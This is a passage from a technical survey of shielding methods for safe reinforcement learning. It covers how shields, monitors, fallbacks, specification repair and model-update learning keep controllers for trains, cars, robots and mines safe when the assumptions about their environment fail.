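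If the opponent stays stronger, the agent can still be sure of staying safe only from states in $W'$, the winning region of the true game, which is never larger than $W$. Even from those states, the old shield may not protect the agent, because it allows actions that lead out of $W'$.

The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* stops protecting the agent altogether once the environment does something the abstraction rules out. Its game counts every later state as won, so the shield allows every action. If those states counted as losses instead, the environment could win from any state by making such a move, and $W$ would be empty.

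In the water tank, for example, the abstraction records the level in one-litre steps and lets it fall by at most one step per second while the valve is closed. Suppose a leak lowers the level from 50.2 to 48.7 litres in one second. The level has skipped a step, so the shield blocks nothing from then on, even though the tank is half full and the old limits would still be useful. A fall from 50.9 to 49.4 litres is just as large but crosses only one boundary, so it fits the abstraction and the shield keeps working. A designer could make the shield restart from the current level after a fall that doesn't fit the abstraction, so that it doesn't stop blocking for good.

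*DCSYNTH* (2017) lists several requirements a designer could set for such cases. The weakest is that the system must keep its commitment as long as the assumption has never failed. A stronger one is that it must do so whenever the assumption currently holds, even if it failed earlier. Another allows at most $k$ failures in any period of $b$ steps.

No shield can meet the last requirement in the distance game, even if failures occur only once per hundred rounds. Each extra step takes away distance that the agent cannot regain while the opponent keeps playing 1, so enough failures will cause a crash. A shield for this game can tolerate only a limited total number of failures.

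### Building in a margin

The most permissive shield leaves no margin for violations of the adversary model. At distance 3 it allows the action −1, which takes the agent to distance 2, where a single reply of 2 causes a crash. If the agent had stayed at 3, the same reply would have left it at distance 1.

To tolerate $k$ violations, the designer adds a counter $m$ to the state, which starts at $k$ and falls by one with each violation. As in the earlier game with a limited number of such moves, the agent can win from $d \geq m+1$. An action $a$ is safe if it passes two tests:

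$$d + a - 1 \geq m + 1 \quad \text{(ordinary reply)}, \qquad d + a - 2 \geq (m-1) + 1 \quad \text{(violation)}.$$

Both simplify to $d + a \geq m + 2$, which gives the following shield:

| Distance | Allowed |
|---|---|
| $m+1$ | +1 |
| $m+2$ | 0, +1 |
| $m+3$ or more | −1, 0, +1 |

This is the ordinary shield moved $m$ steps away from the hazard. At the start $m = k$, so the winning region is $d \geq k+1$. With $k = 1$, the agent may play −1 only from distance 4 or more. From distance 4, a reply of 2 then leaves it at distance 1, where the ordinary shield can take over. The shield can count violations from the agent's action and the distances before and after each turn. A sensor that may always read one step too high also requires an extra step of distance, but that step must be permanent.

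*Synthesis of safety controllers robust to unmodeled intermittent disturbances* (Dallal, Neider and Tabuada, 2016) introduced safety games with rare disturbances, such as a motor failure, that can override the agent's move. The model doesn't state how often these disturbances occur. A strategy is optimally resilient if, from every state, it withstands as many disturbances as possible.

Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017), in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, extended the method from safety games to many other objectives, including liveness. They define a state's resilience as the number of disturbances needed to make the agent lose. Losing states have resilience 0, and the algorithm finds the other finite values by alternating two rules:

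1. If a disturbance can lead from a state to one with resilience $r$, the state gets resilience $r+1$, unless it already has a lower value.
2. If the opponent can force play from a state into one with resilience $r$ without any disturbance, the state gets resilience $r$, again unless it has a lower value.

If a reply of 2 counts as a disturbance, distance $d$ has resilience $d$. Some states may never receive a value. In a safety game, the agent can withstand any number of disturbances from these states, because any crash would happen after finitely many steps, and so after finitely many disturbances. Under other objectives, there are also states from which the agent survives any finite number of disturbances but loses if they never stop. Neider and colleagues give the example of a girl who asks her brother to fetch water in her place, which may anger their father now and then but not forever.

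*Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (2019), which extends the theory to games with infinitely many states, stresses that the environment does not control the disturbances. An opponent that could cause disturbances at will would eventually use up any finite resilience.

An optimally resilient strategy makes a poor shield. In the distance game it always plays +1, which keeps the agent away from the hazard but may never let it finish its task. A designer has to choose a $k$ that leaves the agent enough freedom to do the task.

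*Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design* (Samuel, Mallik and colleagues, 2020) applies the theory to continuous systems. Its example is a robot that serves coffee in an office and sometimes drives through spilled water. If the model allows for water everywhere all the time, no controller can guarantee the task. If the model leaves water out, the robot may skid into a door frame. Samuel and colleagues therefore compute two abstractions on the same grid, one for normal disturbances and one for larger spikes. They treat transitions that appear only in the second as disturbances, and the resulting controller avoids states where a few spikes could cause failure.

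They prefer this to a probabilistic model because the frequency of spikes is often hard to estimate. A success probability also doesn't show whether the robot is guaranteed to succeed when there are no spikes.

The number of tolerable violations depends on the requirements as well as the opponent. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a delivery robot that must avoid an obstacle one cell from its goal. An automated analysis found that the robot could tolerate five violations of the assumption about its movements. After the designer added a requirement, the robot could tolerate only one, as expected from the position of the goal.

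### Limiting the total disturbance

In the earlier braking case, the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared and the filter assumes an opponent of strength $\delta = 2$, so at a closing speed of 10 metres per second it lets the gap shrink to 12.5 metres before it brakes fully. If the true $\delta$ is 4, full braking reduces the closing speed by only 2 metres per second every second. When the gap reaches zero, the closing speed $v$ satisfies

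$$v^2 = 10^2 - 2 \times 2 \times 12.5 = 50,$$

so the vehicles collide at about 7 metres per second. Even with a true $\delta$ of 3, they collide at 5 metres per second.

A filter built for $\delta = 4$ would prevent this by braking at 25 metres, but it would do so on every approach, even if the other vehicle accelerates that hard only rarely and briefly. *LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) instead limits the total disturbance, which allows short, strong peaks. It defines $J(x)$ as the least total disturbance effort that can cause failure from state $x$ while a fixed fallback controls the machine.

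For the car, let the effort be the extra closing speed that the disturbance adds in total, and let the fallback be full braking. The cheapest attack is a single immediate push, because the extra speed then acts for longest. It succeeds if the stopping distance at the new speed is at least the gap $g$, so

$$J(g,v) = \sqrt{2 \times 6 \times g} - v.$$

At a gap of 12.5 metres and a speed of 10 metres per second, $J$ is about 2.2 metres per second. The filter lets the learner act while $J$ is above a chosen budget $D_{\max}$ and otherwise uses the fallback. With a budget of 2.2 metres per second, it intervenes at the same gap as the old filter when the speed is 10 metres per second. At 20 metres per second it brakes at about 41 metres instead of 50, and at 5 metres per second it brakes at 4.4 metres instead of 3.1.

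So and colleagues proved that the exact filter is safe from any state with $J \geq D_{\max}$ if the total disturbance stays below $D_{\max}$. If a failure occurred, there would have been a last moment before it when $J$ equalled $D_{\max}$. The fallback would have been in control from then on, so causing the failure would have required a total disturbance of at least $D_{\max}$, which contradicts the assumption.

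The same argument covers runs whose total exceeds the budget, as long as no single period below the threshold uses up the budget. A steady wind could still cause a crash if it kept $J$ below the threshold for long enough.

In one simulation, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 metres per second had to get through a crowd of five agents that normally moved at 0.9. An adversary briefly pushed nearby agents towards the robot. The new filter achieved a better combination of safety and completed crossings than learned Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs filters did at any disturbance bound tested. Those with small bounds allowed too many collisions, and those with large bounds kept the robot from making progress.

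Brief pushes suit a filter that assumes a total budget, but the new filter also did best with a different kind of model error. In that test, six simulated robots had to swap positions with a motor delay that was absent from training. The Isaacs filter was competitive at moderate delays but got much worse at longer ones. The new filter also did best on a real four-legged robot that had to avoid a small drone, which turned towards the robot at random moments.

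All these tests used a learned approximation of $J$, to which the proof does not automatically apply. The result also depends on the quality of the fallback, as So and colleagues point out.

### An opponent that chooses the probabilities

A safety game assumes the opponent can pick any possible outcome, while an ordinary Markov decision process assumes exact probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in between, the robust Markov decision process. After each action, the opponent picks the probabilities of the next states from a given set, and it may pick differently every time. If the set contains every distribution over the possible outcomes and the accepted risk is zero, the model becomes a safety game.

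The shield limits the probability of a violation over the whole run to $p$. To do so, it first computes an upper bound $\beta(s)$ on the risk from each state if the agent plays as safely as possible. The exact worst-case risk satisfies

$$\beta(s) = \min_a \max_{\mu \in P(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mu}[\beta(s')],$$

with $\beta = 1$ once a violation has occurred. Here $P(s,a)$ is the set of distributions available to the opponent. The shield also keeps a violation budget, which starts at $p$. Before each action, it assigns a new budget of at least $\beta(s')$ to every possible next state $s'$. It allows the action only if the worst-case average of these new budgets is no larger than the current budget.

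This prevents small risks from adding up. In the earlier example of four decisions in a row, each with an option that fails 10% of the time, a limit of 10% per action allowed a total risk of 34%. With a violation budget of 10% for the whole run, the agent can take the risky option once, which uses up the budget, and must then play safely. If the failure probability is only known to be between 5% and 15%, the shield assumes 15%. The agent can then no longer take the risky option with certainty, but it can take it with probability two thirds, because $2/3 \times 15\% = 10\%$.

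Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy the shield allows stays within the limit. Under further assumptions, the shield also allows a policy that earns nearly as much reward as any given safe policy.

The method builds the sets from samples by putting a confidence interval around each probability. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the guarantee holds in the real environment. Sampling alone cannot prove that an outcome is impossible, since a thousand samples without it still leave an upper limit of about 0.4% on its probability at 95% confidence. The method therefore assumes the designer knows which outcomes are possible, or at least the smallest probability any possible outcome can have.

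The tests covered six small environments, including two versions of Pac-Man, with up to 20,000 samples for each state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level, except in one Pac-Man version where small samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield met the limit. As the number of samples grew, rewards under the robust shields approached those under a shield with the exact probabilities. Shields based on simple estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety level when samples were few.

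Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds, which is too few to confirm a limit such as 5%. The intervals describe the opponent that produced the samples. In the Pac-Man tests, the ghost deliberately moves towards the player with probability 40%. If it later always chased the player, its behaviour would probably fall outside the intervals, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

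### Several opponents at once

Even if a designer computes a correct shield for each opponent and allows only the actions that every shield allows, the agent may not be safe against all the opponents at once. Suppose the agent in the distance game stands between two hazards at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$, and each opponent can close its gap by 1 per round. Against either opponent alone, the agent is safe at any distance of 1 or more. But a step away from one hazard is a step towards the other, so the agent cannot change the sum $d_1 + d_2$, while the opponents can reduce it by 2 per round.

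If both distances start at 5, the agent crashes within five rounds whatever it does. In the last round before the crash, both distances may be 1, where one shield allows only a step to the left and the other only a step to the right. A larger starting distance would only delay the crash. The winning region of the joint game is empty, but solving the games separately cannot show this.

Solving the joint game avoids this error, but the game's size grows exponentially with the number of agents. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, tried it on three cars driving in a line, two of them controlled by agents. After 12 hours the computation was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the largest permitted gap from 200 metres to 50, computing the joint shield took 78 minutes. Computing separate shields for the same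 task took 3 seconds.

These separate shields use assume–guarantee reasoning, in which each agent's shield may rely on guarantees from others. In the line of cars, each agent has to keep a safe distance from the car in front. An agent with a car behind it cannot guarantee this alone, because the car behind might ram it. The agent's car would then be damaged and stop, so it could no longer avoid the car in front, which can reverse. The agent's shield therefore assumes that the car behind will not hit it, and the shield of the car behind guarantees this.

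The agents need a fixed order in which each relies only on those before it. Without one, the reasoning could become circular. For example, two drivers might enter a narrow bridge from opposite ends, each assuming that the other will wait. In Brorholt and colleagues' line of ten cars, the order runs from back to front. They computed one shield in 6.5 seconds and used it for all nine agents. They saw no violations, and the cars did not need to communicate.

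The guarantees hold only if the other agents behave as the shields assume. If the fifth car from the back switches off its shield, the four cars behind it are still protected, because their shields do not rely on the fifth car's. The shielded cars in front lose their guarantee, since the fifth car may ram the sixth and the damage can spread forwards.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the need for a fixed order. Its method searches for sets of individual obligations that together imply the group's safety rule, and the agents learn which set to use. Every agent still has to meet its own obligation. If a designer cannot count on an agent to do so, the designer has to model that agent as an opponent, as Brorholt and colleagues do with the driver of the front car.

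## Detecting a broken assumption and falling back

If one car in a line switches off its shield, the shields of the cars ahead go on allowing the same actions as before. To notice such a change, a system needs a monitor that compares what happens with what the model permits. After each step, the monitor tests whether some permitted move explains the transition. In a finite game the test is

$$\exists e \in D: \; s_{k+1} = f(s_k, a_k, e).$$

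For a hybrid system, the model monitor tests whether the assumption still holds. If the test fails, the monitor raises an alarm and a fallback takes control. The system then has to decide when to give control back to the learner.

### When an alarm is in time

The test needs the new state, so it can fail only after the opponent has made the forbidden move. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out that ordinary software can stop and raise an exception, but a physical system cannot go back and try something else. They prove that a fallback preserves safety if it takes over at the start of the violation, from the last state that fitted the model, but a real monitor detects the violation one reading later.

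The fallback must therefore be able to cope with the state that the violation leaves behind. Let $D'$ be a larger set of moves that includes the violations the designer wants to survive. Let $W'$ be the set of states from which the fallback stays safe against every move in $D'$. Besides the usual condition for safe actions, the shield then has to require

$$f(s,a,e) \in W' \quad \text{for every } e \in D' \setminus D.$$

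If no action in a state meets both conditions, that state counts as losing, so the designer has to rerun the backward search. If the monitor needs several steps to notice a violation, the system's state must still be in $W'$ after all of those steps.

The earlier train on wet rails fails this condition. At 20 metres per second, it needs 200 metres to stop if the brakes slow it by 1 metre per second squared, but 333 metres if they slow it by only 0.6. Suppose it starts braking with 230 metres left. When the monitor reports the mismatch a second later, the train needs 314 metres to stop but has only 210, so it passes the end point at about 11 metres per second.

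A train that always started braking at 333 metres would be safe without any alarm. The alarm is useful only if it goes off while the violation is still harmless. For example, the train could test its brakes for one second with at least 333 metres left. If the test shows that the rails are wet, the train keeps braking and stops in time. If they are dry, it can continue to the ordinary limit, provided the rails ahead are dry too.

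All this depends on a limit to how far reality can depart from the model. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer note that without such a limit, a monitor can still trigger the earliest possible response, but nobody can guarantee that the response will be enough.

### Noise, false alarms and hidden violations

A monitor for an exact model would trigger the fallback far too often because of measurement error. Mitsch and Platzer instead test whether the readings are consistent with the model for some true values within the sensor's known error. The controller has to choose actions that are safe for every possible true value, as it does when observations are delayed.

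In Mitsch and Platzer's example, an aircraft measures the constant speed of an intruder with an error of up to 0.1. Two readings of the same speed can differ by at most 0.2, so a simple monitor raises an alarm if consecutive readings differ by more. This monitor misses gradual drift. Readings of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75 pass, although no constant speed fits all three. The first two imply a speed between 0.5 and 0.6, and the third implies at least 0.65. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a running estimate that keeps only the values consistent with the whole history, which catches the drift at the third reading.

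More tolerance means fewer false alarms but more missed violations. Even if only one reading in a thousand triggers a false alarm, a robot that takes ten readings per second falls back about every 100 seconds. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends that evaluations report false alarms, delays and successful recoveries alongside task success, since frequent unnecessary stops do not solve the safety problem.

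A monitor cannot detect some broken assumptions because it checks only what other agents have done so far. For example, a pursuer that can move two cells per step looks harmless as long as it moves only one. A monitor also cannot refute a liveness assumption, such as that a blocked road will eventually clear.

### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | Safe if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Braking or stopping | The agent can stop in time and stay there safely | Some systems have no safe way to stop |
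| Verified backup controller | The state is one from which the backup can recover | The backup's proof may rest on the same broken model |
| Least unsafe action | No guarantee | The ranking of actions may come from the broken model |
| Second shield for a stronger adversary | The state is in that shield's winning region | The real adversary may be stronger still |

Stopping is the obvious fallback for a delivery robot on a pavement, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground by falling back to a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. Stopping can also be unsafe for a pump that keeps a mine from flooding, because the water rises when the pump is off, but running it when methane is present risks an explosion.

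Engineers often use the Simplex architecture to provide a backup controller. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A decision module monitors it and can hand control to a simpler, verified backup. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as a set of safe states that the system never leaves once the backup takes over. A common rule is to switch before the system gets close enough to the edge of this set to reach it within one decision period.

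*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so it does not protect against a broken adversary model. If the wind is stronger than the model allows, the recoverable set may also be wrong, and the decision module may switch too late.

Later versions relax the need for one backup verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace this verification, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the equations of motion from data. Its shield accepts an action only if the backup could then, with high probability, return the system to a known safe set within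 a fixed number of steps.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, use several backup controllers. They work out in advance where each one can recover a robot under different conditions, and the decision module picks the results that fit the current conditions. It can also switch between backups, for instance to recover faster. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than 10% of the time between control commands.

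Falling back to a second shield, built for a stronger opponent, leaves the learner more freedom than a single backup does. In the earlier braking example, at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the shield for an opponent of strength 2 needs a gap of 12.5 metres and the shield for strength 4 needs 25. If the monitor detects the stronger opponent at 30 metres, the second shield can take over and still guarantee safety. At 20 metres it is too late for a guarantee, and full braking is the least unsafe action.

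### Deciding when to resume

A system can become unstable if it keeps switching between two controllers, even if each controller is stable on its own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires a dwell time, a minimum period under the backup controller that lets the system settle before it switches back to the high-performance controller.

A dwell time shows that the machine has settled, but the assumption may still be violated. The system should also check that the state is back in the winning region and that the model again fits the data, using data that could reveal the problem. A train coasting on wet rails moves just as the dry model predicts, so no number of matching readings taken while it coasts can show how well it would brake.

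### Justified speculative control

Justified speculative control (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) lets the learner ignore the controller monitor whenever the last transition did not fit the model. The argument is that the monitor's restrictions come from a model that has just proved wrong, so they may block the action that would help.

Falling back gives up the safety guarantee, which covers only environments that the model describes accurately. For example, when the train brakes on wet rails, the model monitor's check fails, and the learner may then accelerate towards the end point. If the acceleration matches the model, that single matching transition restores the restrictions for the next choice, and the train has to brake again, even if it can no longer stop in time. Fulton and Platzer acknowledged in 2019 that neither this method nor other existing ones gave a formal guarantee after a violation.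 Their 2019 method discards candidate models that the data contradict.

Their 2018 experiments used a simulated car that had to follow another. With 5% probability, an error that was not in the model moved the cars 2 units closer together. After 100,000 training steps, Fulton and Platzer tested the learned policies from 12,848 starting states:

| Outcome | Justified speculative control | Ordinary Q-learning |
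|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 5 | 10,561 |
| Fell too far behind | 12,359 | 2,242 |
| Followed steadily | 484 | 45 |

The restricted learner almost never crashed, but it usually lost the car in front. The comparison is also weak evidence about speculation itself, because the ordinary learner was never restricted. A better test would compare free choice with automatic braking after a violation.

In one variant, the learner gets a reward for returning to states that the model describes. This reduced crashes from 18 to 16 when errors occurred with 25% probability, and from 41 to 34 at 50%.

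### Repairing the specification

Instead of abandoning a broken model, a system can try to correct it. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, do this for specifications written in GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic. A GR(1) specification states the assumptions about the environment ($e$) separately from the guarantees the system ($s$) must meet:

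$$\Big(\theta^e \wedge \mathbf{G}\rho^e \wedge \bigwedge_i \mathbf{GF}\,J_i^e\Big) \rightarrow \Big(\theta^s \wedge \mathbf{G}\rho^s \wedge \bigwedge_j \mathbf{GF}\,J_j^s\Big).$$

$\theta$ describes the initial state, $\rho$ is a rule that every step must follow, and each $J$ must be true infinitely often. With this restricted form, synthesis time grows polynomially instead of the doubly exponential growth for full temporal logic.

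In their mine example, the pump must run after high water and must be off after methane. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees conflict and the shield has no action to allow. The method then goes through these steps:

1. A program called the Environment Checker detects the violation and pauses the agent.
2. A learner weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened. It uses inductive logic programming, which finds logical rules that agree with given examples. In the mine, it drops the assumption that high water and methane never coincide.
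3. A synthesis program checks whether the system can still meet all its guarantees. If it can, the program builds a new shield.
4. If not, the program produces a strategy by which the environment could force a violation. The learner uses this to weaken the guarantees, and the check repeats until a shield exists.

The repaired rule for the mine requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification fits the observed events and that the new shield enforces it. The proof does not cover the guarantees that the repair gave up. Someone also has to decide which guarantee matters more. In this example, Georgescu and colleagues assumed that an explosion is worse than high water.

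They trained agents for 200,000 steps in a mine where the original assumption held, then tested them where it could fail. Success means that an episode met the repaired guarantees throughout:

| Controller | Success in training | Success in the test | Reward in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Learner with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learner with the adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
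| Fixed controller, original specification | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |

The fixed shield in the table allowed any action the agent chose whenever the guarantees conflicted, much as justified speculative control would. The agent then ran the pump despite methane at least once in every test episode, apparently because that earned more reward.

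The second test used the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. Oxygen normally falls by one unit per step, but in the test it fell by two once it reached 48. The original shield failed in every test. The adaptive shield dropped the goals of rescuing divers at the two deepest of four levels, and the submarine never ran out of oxygen. The average reward was 59 with the adaptive shield and 76 with a shield built in advance for the faster loss, but each had only five training runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

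The game suited the method in two ways. The specification already contained a variable for faster oxygen loss, along with assumptions that it would never switch on, so the repair only had to delete one of those assumptions. The change also came early enough for the submarine to surface. From the greatest depth, 92, surfacing takes 23 steps and uses 46 units of oxygen at the faster rate, and the submarine had 48. If the change had come at 40 units, the original shield could have let the submarine go too deep to return, and no new shield could have saved it.

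### What protects the agent during the repair

Unlike a simulation, a real mine can't be stopped while the agent pauses. In the experiment's model, high water begins at 10, the maximum level is 18, and water can rise by 2 units per step, so the mine can fill up in four steps if the pump stays off after the water reaches 10. Georgescu and colleagues warn that the repair loop can become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent.

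The agent therefore needs a fallback that keeps it safe during the repair and leaves it in a state from which the new shield can win. This fallback cannot rely on the assumption that has just failed. A designer can avoid the wait by computing shields for likely violations in advance, as with the second *Seaquest* shield, and keep online repair for unforeseen ones.

An uncooperative agent could also cause alarms on purpose. A pedestrian who knows that odd movements make a delivery robot stop can hold it up indefinitely, and an opponent that keeps breaking assumptions could make a repair program drop one goal after another. Georgescu and colleagues leave adversarial settings to future work.

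## Narrowing down an unknown environment while staying safe

A designer who can foresee how the environment might differ from the model can build all the possibilities into the shield at the start, rather than rely on a repair program that starts only after an assumption has failed. The shield is strict at first because it has to protect the agent in the worst case, and it loosens as observations rule possibilities out. Two such methods for hybrid systems are µlearning, which keeps a list of candidate models, and adaptive shields, which keep bounds on unknown quantities.

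### Acting safely in every remaining model

µlearning, short for model update learning, is the method that Fulton and Platzer introduced in 2019 for agents with several possible models. It starts with a finite set $M$ of models, each with a safety proof and the two ModelPlex monitors derived from it. Here $\text{cm}_m(s,a)$ means that the controller monitor of model $m$ accepts action $a$, and $\text{mm}_m(s,a,s')$ that its model monitor accepts the observed transition. Each round has four steps:

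1. Discard every model that the last transition contradicts, keeping $\{m \in M : \text{mm}_m(s_{\text{prev}}, a_{\text{prev}}, s)\}$.
2. List the actions that are safe in all remaining models, $\{a : \text{cm}_m(s,a) \text{ for every } m \in M\}$.
3. Let the learner choose one of them.
4. Carry out the action, observe the new state and reward, and update the policy.

Suppose a train's brakes have a nominal strength of $B = 5$ metres per second squared but slow it at only $\theta B$, where the effectiveness $\theta$ depends on the rails and could be 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Ignoring the decision period, the train needs about 80, 57 or 44 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so at first it must keep 80 metres free. One second of full braking would reduce its speed to 17.5, 16.5 or 15.5 metres per second. If the measured speed is 15.5, only 0.9 remains possible, and from then on the train needs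 to keep only about 44 metres free when travelling at 20 metres per second.

### Why the agent is safe before it knows the right model

Fulton and Platzer prove that the system never reaches an unsafe state if $M$ contains an accurate model $m^*$. As long as $m^*$ is in $M$, every action must pass the controller monitor of $m^*$, so the safety proof for $m^*$ covers the action. The environment then moves as $m^*$ describes, so the next state is safe. The transition also passes the model monitor of $m^*$, so $m^*$ stays in $M$ for the next round.

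The agent can stay safe without knowing which model is $m^*$. A wrong candidate can make the shield block a harmless action, but it can't make the shield allow an action that $m^*$ forbids.

The safety guarantee depends on $m^*$ being in the set. If the true effectiveness is 0.8, the train's speed after one second is 16 metres per second, which contradicts all three candidates and leaves the set empty. Every action then counts as "safe in every remaining model", so the published algorithm would let the train accelerate towards the end point. A designer should add a rule that triggers the fallback when no model is left. With $\theta = 0.8$, full braking would still stop the train in time, but with $\theta = 0.4$ the train would need 100 metres to stop, and the shield kept only 80 free.

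The method also needs at least one action that is safe in all remaining models. Fulton and Platzer make this part of the definition of a µlearning process, so a designer has to check it separately. The condition can fail even when each model has a safe action. For example, one model of a car might contain an obstacle just ahead, so the car must brake, while another contains a lorry close behind that cannot stop, so the car must not brake.

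### Choosing actions as experiments

Discarding a model can make the shield more permissive, so the agent has a reason to look for evidence. In the active version of µlearning, the agent uses the models' predictions to find safe actions whose results would contradict some of the models. A setting called the elimination rate determines how often the agent must take such an action.

Fulton and Platzer prove that the probability of a wrong model surviving tends to zero if, in every state, each wrong model has an action that is safe in all remaining models and whose result would contradict that model. This is a strong condition. A train can meet it by braking while moving, but braking while stationary doesn't rule out any models.

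If an agent has few chances to experiment, picking just any informative action may not be enough. In one of Fulton and Platzer's examples, the agent can set a variable $x$ to 0 or 1 only once, after which $x$ changes at the rate $F$. The candidates are $F = 0$, $F = 5$ and $F = x$. Suppose $F = 0$ is correct. Setting $x$ to 0 rules out $F = 5$, but $x$ would also stay at 0 under $F = x$, so that candidate can never be ruled out. Setting $x$ to 1 would have ruled out both.

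### Changing a model together with its proof

To build the candidates, Fulton and Platzer use verification-preserving model updates. Such an update takes a model with its safety proof and returns a changed model with a new proof. The differential equations in a model are assumptions about the world, whereas the controller's guards follow from those equations and the safety requirement. A change to the equations therefore calls for matching changes to the guards and the proof. The library includes these updates:

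| Update | What it does |
|---|---|
| Set a parameter | Replaces a symbol, such as the maximum braking force, with a measured value |
| Refine a worst-case bound | Replaces a constant bound with a closer approximation |
| Add a disturbance | Adds noise to the equations and adjusts the guards |
| Make an obstacle move | Lets a fixed obstacle move in a circle and keeps the vehicle away from the whole circle |
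| Learn linear dynamics | Derives equations from recorded data, then a controller and its proof |

These updates are easiest to apply at design time, because computing new models and proofs takes a lot of work. Fulton and colleagues suggest also doing this during operation. A system whose predictions fail would diagnose the failure, build a better model and derive a new proved controller from it. In exploratory experiments, they gave a program a list of its available actions and let it learn their effects. The resulting limits on its actions were far better than those based on the designers' prior assumptions. As with specification repair, the system needs a fallback until the new controller is ready.

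### Cruise control and a crosswalk

Fulton and Platzer tested µlearning on a simulated car that had to follow another. The relative acceleration of the two cars was multiplied by an unknown factor, which stayed constant during each episode of up to 100 steps but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, µlearning had no crashes, while justified speculative control, which lets the learner act freely after a mismatch, had 204. µlearning also earned considerably more reward.

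The result shows the value of having a set of models that includes the correct one. µlearning could identify the unknown factor, while justified speculative control had only one model and no way to correct it. The simulation did not test what happens when no model in the set is correct. Fulton and Platzer also translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the proofs do not cover the code that ran.

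In a second test, a car had to get through an intersection with another car in it and then pass a crosswalk. A pedestrian near the crosswalk might keep walking along the pavement or step into the road. Each part of the trip had its own models, and the car restored the full set of models whenever it finished a part. The reset matters because the other car's behaviour at the intersection is no evidence about how the pedestrian will behave. Resetting is safe if every state where one part can end is a safe starting state for the next.

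### Why good behaviour cannot rule out a hostile agent

The pedestrian is harder to learn about than the brakes. Consider two models, one in which the pedestrian stays on the pavement and one in which the pedestrian may step into the road at any time. Every step along the pavement fits both. In general, if $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the moves that two otherwise identical models permit, then

$$D_1 \subseteq D_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \big(\text{mm}_1(s,a,s') \Rightarrow \text{mm}_2(s,a,s')\big).$$

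Any observation that fits the narrower model, in which the pedestrian is harmless, also fits the wider one, in which the pedestrian may step into the road. Seeing the pedestrian step into the road would rule out the narrower model, but if the pedestrian always stays on the pavement, no experiment can rule out the wider one. The condition for eliminating wrong models then fails.

An agent that intends to attack later can behave exactly like a harmless one until then. As long as the model that permits the attack stays in the set of candidate models, the shield protects against the attack but never loosens the restrictions this requires. Removing that model because no attack has happened yet would also remove the protection.

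The distance game shows how restrictive this can be. Suppose the opponent can close the gap by at most 1 per round in one candidate model and by at most 2 in the other. The winning region against the stronger opponent is empty, so no action is safe in both models. Even a thousand rounds in which the opponent never closes the gap by more than 1 would not rule out the stronger model.

Candidate models of the brakes can be falsified because each one predicts a definite result. If $\theta$ could take any value from 0.5 to 0.9 at each moment, a good reading would give no information about the next one. The shield can still loosen its restrictions around other agents when the physical situation changes. For example, the car may drive on once the pedestrian has walked past the crosswalk and can no longer enter it, even though no model has been refuted.

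### Bounds that tighten during operation

The list of candidates for $\theta$ missed the value 0.8, and a longer list could miss others. The adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues instead use bounds that the system tightens as it learns. In one of their train models, a command $u$ produces the acceleration

$$a = \theta u + \varphi,$$

where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. If $\underline{\theta}$ is a proven lower bound on $\theta$ and $\bar{\varphi}$ an upper bound on $\varphi$, full braking slows the train at a rate of at least $\underline{\theta}B - \bar{\varphi}$. From speed $v$, the train can therefore stop within

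$$\frac{v^2}{2(\underline{\theta}B - \bar{\varphi})}$$

metres. With $B = 5$, $v = 20$ and $\varphi = 0$, this gives:

| Proven lower bound on $\theta$ | Stopping distance the shield must assume (m) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 |
| 0.7 | 57 |
| 0.8 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 44 |

Raising the bound from 0.5 to 0.9 frees 36 metres of track, even though the brakes have not changed. The guard for acceleration also uses an upper bound on $\theta$, because a train that responds more strongly to the command travels further before it can brake.

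The bounds are symbols in the proof, like $A$ and $B$ in the basic train model, so the system can tighten them without a new proof. Besides the usual conditions on the invariant, the designer must prove that at least one permitted action always exists, which µlearning only assumes. Tighter bounds must also never make a safe state unsafe, so that learning cannot leave the agent without a safe action.

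### Getting a bound from noisy measurements

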